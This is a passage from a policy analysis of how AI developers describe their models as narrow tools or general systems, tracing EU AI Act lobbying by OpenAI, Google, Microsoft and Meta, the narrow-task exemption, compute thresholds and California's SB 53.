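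That was a defensible judgment about GPT-4. But the post gave no number or test for the threshold, so nobody could use it to tell when a later product had crossed it. OpenAI has since sold agents that work for hours, and it treated Codex-Max as High in biology. Its framework now has much more detail than the 2023 post on when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has described AI to two audiences in nearly opposite ways. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, told the same Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that uncontrollable general intelligence was "science fiction". He described AI as a software program limited by its training, inputs and type of output, and concluded that people would always decide how much power to give it. He wanted stricter licensing only for high-risk uses. At an Nvidia conference in Washington in October 2025,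 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that AI was work, not a tool, because AI systems are workers that can use tools.

AI advanced in the two years between these statements, and both men may have described the technology accurately as they saw it. The change still matters for Dally's argument, because people who buy AI systems as workers have already decided to hand over some of the decisions he expected them to keep.

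Meta reassured the public by pointing to how limited AI systems still were. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. His argument concerned loss of control and did not cover misuse. Meta has since tested for misuse, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the chemical, biological and cyber risks of one of its models before release.

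Elon Musk's company xAI has mostly not used such labels. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company's models "push the frontier of AI capabilities" and gives this as the reason for evaluating them. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. These documents show that a company can boast about a model and accept that the boast calls for more tests, but they don't establish how good the tests are.

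### Cohere's case against a cartel

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a September 2026 essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few dominant Silicon Valley firms write safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast AI advances. He accused them of using fear as a pretext to escape competition law and called the result a cartel.

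Banks, telephone networks and defense ministries use Cohere's products, and Gomez acknowledged that failures there could disrupt financial systems, infrastructure and national security. He warned that AI that finds weaknesses in a company's own code can also find them in other people's, and that attacks are becoming cheaper faster than defenses are improving. "AI needs guardrails," he wrote, but he disputed who should write them and whose interests they would protect.

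Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms special status as rating organizations and did not publish criteria that would have let others qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms with this status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cited a 1985 European exemption from competition law, which car manufacturers won by arguing that they needed to control who sold and repaired their vehicles because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

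Both precedents are good reasons to publish the criteria for evaluators and let new evaluators compete, but not to test less. The rating agencies failed largely because they were too lenient towards the companies that paid them, and an AI developer of any size that hires its own auditor could cause the same problem. Gomez's subtitle itself calls for "evidenced standards".

Cohere's CEO took his case to a wider public in the same week. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported that he objected to leaving a "small group of companies" in charge of safety. Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026) reported that he disputed doomsday predictions at a conference and gave the government officials on his panel three things to do.

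Cohere has interests here as well. Fortune (2026) describes it and the French company Mistral as among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China, and Gomez tells governments that a foreign supplier can cut off their access. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere signed a letter from Nvidia's Huang supporting models whose weights anyone can download, and that Anthropic did not. Cohere also sells models that run on a customer's own machines, so rules requiring a developer to monitor every use would probably cost it more than they would cost a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

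Still, Gomez's position is not an example of the "not frontier" label. Cohere has published a safety framework for frontier models, as have Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A smaller company can reasonably object to rules that its larger rivals wrote, but it would need evidence about its own models to justify an exemption.

### What investors read

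US law requires public companies to describe their main risks in securities filings, and investors may sue over a known risk that a company left out. Lawyers therefore tend to write these descriptions broadly, so a warning doesn't mean that the company expects the harm.

Microsoft warned in its annual report for the 2024 fiscal year that poor practices in developing or deploying AI could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society". The warning covers AI made by Microsoft or by others, including OpenAI, with no exception for products that serve a single domain. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also warned investors about harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination and cybersecurity problems related to AI, and did not suggest that specialized products were free of these risks.

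The narrow framing is missing from the passages where a company has most reason to be cautious. This is weak evidence against the framing, because lawyers would list the risk even if engineers thought it remote. But a year before Suleyman's essay, Microsoft was not relying on narrowness to limit what it told investors. A filing that explained how a domain restriction reduces a particular risk would support the label much better than an essay, because the company could be liable if the explanation were misleading.

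### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla gave buyers and a regulator different descriptions of the same product. It sold a package called Full Self-Driving Capability, but in letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that neither this package nor the company's Autopilot feature was an autonomous system. The lawyer classified the feature for city streets as Level 2, meaning the car assists with steering and speed while a human driver supervises constantly, and did not expect that to change in the final release. The legal transparency site PlainSite obtained and published the letters.

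California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles to get a permit and to report how often a human had to take over, but these requirements did not apply to Level 2 features. In January 2021, a few weeks after the second letter, Elon Musk told investors that he was highly confident the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year.

Tesla's letters may well have been accurate. The cars did need a driver, and promising future autonomy didn't make their existing features autonomous. But in December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving to buyers was deceptive. By then Tesla had added the word "Supervised" to the Full Self-Driving name.

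AI developers could be tempted in the same way to use the bolder name for customers and the more modest one for regulators, but their products differ from driving automation in important ways. Officials can check a claim about driving automation against an agreed scale, based on whether the human or the system is responsible for the driving, but there is no comparable scale for whether a language model is narrow. A car's driver also usually wants to avoid a crash, whereas a person who misuses a language model intends the harm. Finally, crashes happen often enough for regulators to learn from them, but regulators should not rely on learning from pandemics in the same way.

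Tesla sent its modest description to the agency that enforced the rule, whereas Suleyman published his in an essay and Microsoft's technical report openly lists the tests the company left out.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Many people suspect AI companies of the opposite, exaggerating how dangerous their products are. When their leaders warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. They might gain rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or publicity, since calling a product dangerous also suggests that it is very capable. Like Gomez, former OpenAI executive Zack Kass spoke of a cartel. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports his claim that the AI giants want cartel-like policy, though he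 also called coordination on safety "a very hard problem".

Employees as well as chief executives have issued warnings. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development across the whole frontier, including at their own companies.

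It's hard to explain all of those signatures as marketing. But the statement doesn't settle the matter, because employees often own shares in their companies, a slowdown could protect the firms already ahead, and sincere people can be wrong. Motives are generally a poor guide here, since nearly everyone in the argument has something to gain, including the companies that want fewer rules.

Specific claims are easier to check. Dawn Song, whose comment appears with the employees' statement, pointed to two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Gomez, who thinks the large companies are using fear for their own ends, gave a similar warning about hacking. Exaggeration is less plausible when people with opposed commercial interests agree on a danger and others can repeat the tests. Forecasts about losing control of future systems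 don't yet have that support, so the charge of exaggeration is harder to dismiss.

A company can also exaggerate and play down danger at the same time, by describing its future systems as a threat to civilization and the product on sale as an ordinary tool. OpenAI drew this contrast in its 2023 post on superintelligence, which proposed an international inspectorate for future systems and light rules for existing ones. Both descriptions could be true if the product is weak enough. Testing the product for dangerous capabilities would show whether it is, but Microsoft did not do this for MAI-Thinking-1.

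## What the EU lobbying records show

While the EU was writing its AI Act, the developers of the largest models mostly told officials that a general model has no set purpose, so whoever gives it one should carry the legal duties. They rarely said that their products were narrow, though either argument would spare them much the same checks.

Successive drafts show how the text changed, but they seldom show that a company's request caused the change, because governments, trade groups and rival companies often wanted it too.

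### A law built around purpose

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already classified AI systems by use, and most systems outside the high-risk category would face few rules or none. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the concept of "intended purpose" behind this approach to EU product-safety law. The concept suited the statistical software that worried regulators at the time, but it did not fit GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in June 2020 without a particular purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute the mismatch to path dependence, since the Commission had already set out its approach in February 2020. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, quotes Council minutes that fit this explanation, in which the Commission had not thought it necessary to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

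The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, followed that logic in November 2021 and left general models out. Its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), drafted by Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency, treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so putting one on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that then sold the system for a regulated use would count as its provider and take on the duties. The recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, gives examples such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, so the drafters may have been thinking of components rather than systems like ChatGPT.

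The governments had their own reasons. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), when a company builds general-purpose technology into another product, the original developer may have little or no influence over whether that product complies. Several member states also worried about costs for small firms. Neither document mentions lobbying, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because diplomats in the Council don't have to declare their meetings with lobbyists.

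France held the presidency next and reversed course in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted the exclusion. It applied some high-risk duties, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation, to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way. For these systems, "intended purpose" would mean possible use, so a developer could no longer avoid the duties by saying its model had no intended purpose.

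The French text exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to make that exclusion in good faith, and it didn't count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Member states disagreed about the plan from the start. According to the minutes Schyns obtained of a meeting on 17 May 2022, some welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI out of the law altogether.

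### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, part of which appears in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper on the draft law.

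"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, adding that the model had capabilities that people could employ in high-risk ways. OpenAI argued that the risk arises when somebody applies the model to something risky. That was correct under the 2021 proposal, where "high-risk" meant a listed use. It is less convincing as a general account of danger, because OpenAI concedes in the same sentence that the model has these capabilities before anyone applies it. OpenAI was not claiming that GPT-3 was narrow, since it advertised the model in the same paragraph for a wide variety of language tasks, from translation to answering questions.

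The white paper also weakens the Council's original reason for leaving general models out, because in it OpenAI described having a good deal of influence over its customers. Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's own servers, so the company could review who signed up, monitor what they built and stop repeated abuse. OpenAI would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to get suggestions for a job posting that a person would check.

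OpenAI thought it already qualified for the French exemption, and it objected to the condition about misuse. Studying how people might misuse a model would give a company "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and so disqualify it, which meant a company could keep the exemption by avoiding the subject. This is a good objection, and Narayanan and Kapoor later described a similar incentive not to test models for hacking. The good-faith requirement might have excluded a company that deliberately avoided studying misuse, but officials would have had to prove that this was deliberate.

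OpenAI proposed deleting the whole paragraph, including the good-faith requirement, and exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable measures against the risks it found. A provider that met these conditions would have been exempt even if it expected misuse despite its own rules, whereas the French draft required such a provider to meet the high-risk duties. Some scrutiny would have remained, but the provider would have done most of it itself, without the draft's detailed requirements on data and documentation.

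The paper also addressed a European Parliament draft that would have made text generators high-risk if readers could mistake their output for human writing. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's labeling rules. It also wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment each time, and offered to reverse any update that turned out to cause harm.

OpenAI came close to using the "tool" label when it discussed hiring and education. It argued that a system that drafts a job description "supports the human decision maker as an assistant", and that a person finalizes the text. It wanted the high-risk list to cover systems that decide who gets a job or a place at a school, not systems that write job advertisements or exam questions. This distinction is a sensible way to protect applicants, because writing an advertisement, even badly, doesn't reject anyone. OpenAI accepted that a system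 should be high-risk if an employer relies on it as a primary input to hiring decisions.

OpenAI was not asking to skip tests for catastrophic risk. The white paper discusses disinformation, deepfakes and hate speech but not weapons or loss of control, and the draft Act had no systemic-risk category yet. Eight months later Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for the most capable models, which would mean regulating a model based on its abilities, regardless of who used it. The two positions are compatible if GPT-3 fell below any sensible threshold, but the white paper didn't propose one.

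The version of the Act that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and left out the clause about text that seems human. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. That is fair for those two results, but larger companies had made similar requests, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused them. The Parliament also put new duties on "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and OpenAI said it had supported making them a separate category.

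OpenAI did not deny the requests. A spokesperson told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for the paper and that the company had commented on the draft as it then stood. The spokesperson said the law had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. The timing supports part of this reply, because OpenAI sent the paper about two months before it released ChatGPT.

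### What Google and Microsoft asked for

Much of the evidence about other companies comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which published Schyns's report. The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and its writing reflects that position. It also obtained many lobbying papers through freedom of information requests and quotes from them. The quotations are better evidence than the group's commentary, although they are short and the group selected them.

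Google wrote in a July 2022 paper for the Commission that general-purpose AI systems "are not themselves high-risk". OpenAI used almost the same words two months later. Google also called some of the high-risk rules, including those on data governance and transparency, "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no separate section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose of a general purpose tool". BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft helped to create, argued that people use general-purpose AI mainly in low-risk cases.

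The US government made a similar argument in an unofficial paper in September 2022, calling such duties "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Schyns presents this as support for American companies, and it was, regardless of who came up with the argument.

In December 2022 the Council put off deciding how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, which the companies had asked to have excluded. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) reports that the Council's agreed position left this to a later Commission act, after a detailed impact assessment. Schyns concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked but admits that the Council's secrecy makes this hard to establish. The Council had also excluded general models entirely a year earlier, so some governments may have needed little persuading.

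In the Parliament, the conservative ECR group proposed an amendment saying that general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only," fall under the Act. The wording came from the Council's own text of November 2021, which shows how easily an idea can spread without a company's help. The Greens and the Left instead wanted a rule that any system with undetermined uses is high-risk.

Schyns also found that by mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them and civil society groups for 13%. Google had the most meetings, 28, followed by the consumer organization BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

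The figures came from Parltrack, a service that collects data from the Parliament's website. Researchers counted a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI or a similar phrase, or if it concerned the Parliament's special committee on AI. Reporting meetings is voluntary for most members, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, don't have to report any, so the true number is probably higher. The entries also don't show how many meetings concerned general-purpose models. The count is good evidence that industry had more access than its critics did, but not that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

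### After ChatGPT

In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". By June the Parliament had replaced the proposal with lighter duties for foundation models.

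From January to mid-October, Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

During the final negotiations, the large companies began to disagree about which models to regulate. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft wanted rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". This is the "below the frontier" argument, but Microsoft made it mostly for other developers' benefit, since its partner OpenAI had some of the most capable models on the market and they would have stayed in scope. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market.

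Google wanted the law to cover less. In September it had argued that the law should apply only to the most capable models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Under that proposal, a model that could help make a weapon would escape the rules if nobody deployed it for a listed use such as hiring. In October Google asked negotiators to reject the special category for the most capable models, which it compared to regulating the details of how a company produces a car instead of crash-testing it. The comparison works against Google's conclusion, at least for dangerous-capability tests. These tests examine a finished model much as a crash test examines a finished car, and drivers are not expected to run crash tests themselves.

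Meta sent member states a 134-page document that set the three institutions' versions of the Act side by side, with a fourth column in which Meta suggested new wording for dozens of articles. Few other organizations could afford to lobby in such detail, and officials might well find ready-made wording useful. But the document doesn't show how much of that wording negotiators used.

### France, Germany and Italy

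In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and wanted the AI Act to regulate applications instead. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue, and Corporate Europe Observatory thought the whole law might be at risk. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, drafted a compromise, but the three governments still did not support it at the end of the month, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

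Two of these countries had young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. Mistral, a French start-up, raised €105 million four weeks after its launch in May 2023, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha raised $500 million that year. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a loss of productivity compared with the United States.

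The French government's position matched Mistral's interest, and O connected the two, but this doesn't show that Mistral wrote French policy. A government that hopes to build a national AI industry has its own reasons to dislike the rules, and Germany's economy minister spoke openly about Europe's competitiveness.

The three governments lost on the central issue. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a law that puts duties on general-purpose models themselves, with additional duties for the most capable. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that the negotiators severely weakened these duties and left much of the detail to a voluntary code. Even so, the law is hard to describe as a victory for the companies that wanted no duties on models.

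### Who should carry the duties

Critics usually give too little weight to industry's argument about responsibility. A company that uses a model for hiring knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and what happens to rejected candidates, so it can check whether the system treats women and men alike in that setting. The model's developer can't do this for every possible customer, and Microsoft was right that nobody can measure a system's accuracy at an unknown task. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI were inconsistent with the Act's risk-based approach. DigitalEurope, a technology trade group, wanted companies to be free to divide the responsibilities among themselves by contract.

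The argument is much weaker for facts that only the developer can discover. A clinic that buys a chatbot can't inspect the data behind the model, and it lacks the staff and access to find out whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen. If the clinic has to test for that, nobody will do it. The 2022 lobbying papers mostly didn't address this difference because the high-risk rules concerned safety and fundamental rights in particular uses. By late 2023 the negotiators were discussing models whose abilities their own developers might not fully understand, so the argument no longer covered the whole problem.

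Small firms appear on both sides. Those that develop models fear the cost of model-level rules. Mistral, which had eighteen staff in 2023, couldn't run a compliance department like Google's. But far more small firms build products on other companies' models, and they have to do the compliance work themselves if the developer has no duties. For this reason, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members not to sign BSA's letter. Its secretary general told Schyns that large technology companies had approached some members for signatures. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It said it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would have fallen under the rules too.

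The French text of 2022 had already offered small developers an exemption, and a company of Mistral's size would probably have qualified. Such an exemption makes sense for paperwork but little sense for dangerous-capability tests, because a small team with enough money and computing power can train a model as dangerous as a large company's. Governments could address the cost with a lighter procedure and public help to run the tests, without assuming that the model is safe.

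### Where the narrow-task exemption came from

Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was automatically high-risk. Many companies disliked this, including Uber, which told the Commission that it was "problematic" to classify all AI systems used in employment as high-risk instead of assessing them case by case. OpenAI had the same aim in its request about job descriptions and exam questions, but it wanted to reword the list rather than add a general exemption.

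The Council's December 2022 position contained an early form of the exemption. It left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and required the Commission to explain that phrase within a year of the law's start, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). Commenting on this wording, at least one participant in Council discussions supported further clarifying the list's scope. BusinessEurope worried that waiting for the Commission's explanation would leave investors uncertain.

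Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after OpenAI's white paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The exemption does resemble what OpenAI requested, but the timing doesn't prove that the request led to it, and many other companies also wanted fewer systems on the list.

In 2023 the Parliament instead proposed that providers who thought their system posed no significant risk could notify the authorities and avoid the high-risk duties. Microsoft supported the idea but thought the authorities lacked the staff to handle the notifications. It preferred that companies assess their systems internally and hand over the assessment only on request.

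During the final negotiations the Commission proposed a "filter", a list of conditions under which a system would not count as high-risk. Providers would decide for themselves whether their systems met the conditions, with guidelines from the Commission. The Parliament's lawyers objected that this gave producers "wide room" to decide whether their systems were high-risk and seemed to conflict with the law's general aim. More than a hundred civil society organizations called it a dangerous loophole. But the negotiators agreed to the filter in principle in late October 2023, after some changes. The enacted exemption for a "narrow procedural task" is one of the filter's conditions.

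Companies clearly wanted this kind of exemption, and all three institutions drafted one. It is not known whether any company supplied the words "narrow procedural task."

### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Act left many details of the duties on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which companies could sign voluntarily. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it and that about 1,000 participants could comment. Model developers also got separate workshops with the experts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organization LobbyControl, found that other participants had no access to these workshops and, according to its sources, never received the minutes. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers.

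Some of this difference is defensible, because the experts needed to know what developers could test. Keeping the minutes from everyone else is harder to justify. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few leading American companies again had privileged access as drafting came to an end.

The clearest example of a draft changing as companies had asked concerns discrimination. The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, to make it optional, and the third draft did so. The shared wording strongly suggests that the companies coordinated. This case is also about the strongest evidence of influence in these records, though the experts may have had other reasons for the change, such as a view that discrimination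 depends mostly on how a customer uses a model.

The mandatory list included catastrophic dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and the campaigners quote no request from either company to remove them. The companies argued that the Code went beyond the Act and would hurt innovation, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The quoted papers did not rely on a claim that the models were narrow or merely tools. The old argument about responsibility did return in another form. Civil society groups protested that the third draft moved the assessment of some risks onto companies that build products on the models.

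Politics had also moved in the companies' favor. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Commission now wanted to cut red tape and make Europe a leader in AI. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Even so, industry didn't get everything it wanted. When the final Code came out in July, CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that it still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

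### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under one change, providers that used the narrow-task exemption would no longer have to register their systems in a public EU database, though they would still have to show the authorities their reasoning on request.

This is nearly what Microsoft had asked for in 2023. But the proposal came two years later, and the Commission wanted to reduce many kinds of paperwork, so the similarity is weak evidence that Microsoft caused the proposal. The change would have mattered more to outsiders than to regulators, because without a register, a journalist or a rejected job applicant can't easily find out that a company has called its hiring software narrow, and so can't challenge the claim.

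Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that the omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by large technology companies. Apple, Snap, TikTok and several trade groups rejected the campaigners' claims, while Google and Meta did not respond, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The campaigners had earlier calculated from the EU's transparency register that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. That money paid for lobbying on many laws besides the AI Act, and we can't tell from the total who asked for the change to registration.

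By April 2026 the governments were negotiating the omnibus with the Parliament. The presidency asked them for room to compromise on five topics, including new prohibitions, safety components and the division of powers between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Registration was not one of the five, so it was probably no longer a major point of dispute between the governments and the Parliament.

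## Where the law draws the line between narrow and general

The resulting AI Act gives a company's stated purpose considerable weight when the company sells a system for a sensitive use such as hiring, and almost none when it releases a general-purpose model. American state laws mostly draw the line by training compute. A company can sometimes change its legal duties by redescribing a product, but it can't easily escape those on catastrophic risk that way. The duties on catastrophic risk have other gaps, the largest probably for specialized biological models and models a company never releases.

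### General-purpose models in the EU

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of a variety of other systems. This holds "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a broad model sold only as a coding assistant is still general-purpose. A model falls outside the definition if its capabilities are narrow.

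The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how to count them. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks, so it uses a rough threshold of 10²³ operations instead. The model must also be able to generate written or spoken language, or turn text into images or video. Code counts as text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so those that generate it can usually do a wider range of tasks.

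Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, gives the original compute threshold as 10²². The Commission raised it to 10²³ after concluding that its examples below that level were unrepresentative, since universities and nonprofits had trained those models purely for research. The new threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

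The Commission allows for exceptions, and its examples of excluded models include several trained with 10²⁴ operations. A chess model or a weather model doesn't meet the criterion because it can't generate language. A model that reads text aloud or writes songs with lyrics meets it, and is excluded only if it can't do much else competently. The guidelines don't specify which tests would show this or how poorly the model must perform on them, and the provider makes the first judgment. The Commission may take benchmarks into account later, which would make a false claim easier to catch.

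Many products sold for one task are fine-tuned versions of another developer's general model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3×10²⁴ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁴ on fine-tuning, which few would do. Even then, the Commission limits the company's duties to documenting what it changed. The original developer keeps its own duties, but it may never have tested the modified version.

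### Contesting the presumption of systemic risk

The duties on catastrophic risk start at the next threshold, 10²⁵ operations. A provider has to estimate a model's compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. It must report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

Article 52 lets the provider argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. Arguments about capability can succeed only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider's duties apply in the meantime.

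The purpose a provider sells a model for would hardly affect whether it falls in the category, because classification depends on what the model can do. A provider also can't get its model out of the category by promising safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that is still there.

A developer whose model is behind the frontier could have a much stronger case for exemption, because the category is for models that match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that level to change as capabilities increase. A model trained with 2×10²⁵ operations might be among the most advanced one year and have a decent case for exemption two years later. METR's template for smaller developers avoids this problem by using a fixed date.

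If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds. The procedure in the guidelines has no step at which the Commission publishes the provider's arguments or its own decision, so a provider could contest the presumption, and even win, without the public knowing. However, Article 52 requires a public list of systemic-risk models, and the absence of a well-known model from that list would be a clue that its provider had won.

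### Listed uses and the "narrow procedural task"

For hiring, education and the other sensitive uses on the Act's list, the provider's intention matters much more. Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. It must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
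- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, a copy of the Act's own explanation of these conditions, includes examples. Software that finds duplicates among a large number of applications performs a narrow procedural task, and so does software that sorts incoming documents into categories. A program that polishes the tone of a finished letter improves earlier human work. A program that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern detects deviations, and one that translates documents before an official reads them does preparatory work.

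Most of these are harmless, but "sorts documents into categories" could describe very different products. One recruitment program might separate résumés from cover letters, while another separates promising applicants from weak ones. The exemption shouldn't cover the second program, because it materially influences who gets the job. That program would probably also be excluded for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their work performance, reliability or behavior. The bar on profiling depends on what a system does, regardless of its stated purpose.

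The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, and no official has to approve the claim in advance, so a wrong claim could go uncorrected for years. In its negotiating position of March 2026, the Council restored the registration duty that the Commission had proposed dropping.

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026 but released a draft on 19 May. Under the draft, the exception is narrow, and a disclaimer doesn't take a product out of the high-risk category. This fits the definition of intended purpose, which covers a provider's sales material as well as its instructions. For example, a company that advertises software for ranking job candidates can't avoid the high-risk category by ruling out that use in the manual.

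The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and also made two changes that affect labels in opposite directions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both. One adds a clause to the definition of a safety component, which decides whether some AI in regulated products is high-risk. Under the new clause, a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which gives the provider's description more weight.

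The other change is a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if it hasn't installed reasonable safeguards and the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A provider can't avoid the ban by calling its product a general photo editor. Legislators could use similar wording for other dangerous abilities, although checking whether a system gives real help with a weapon is much harder than checking whether it makes these images.

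The narrow-task exemption has no bearing on catastrophic risk, because the duties on the underlying model stay in place.

### The United States and South Korea

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Only a foundation model can count as a frontier model, and only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, while smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a report when they release a model.

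The word "designed" makes a label slightly more useful to a developer than it is in the EU. A developer could argue that it designed a model for coding and never aimed for generality, an argument for which the EU definition gives no basis. Even under the "designed" wording, the argument would be hard to sustain for a model trained on most of the internet, especially if the developer also advertised the model's general reasoning.

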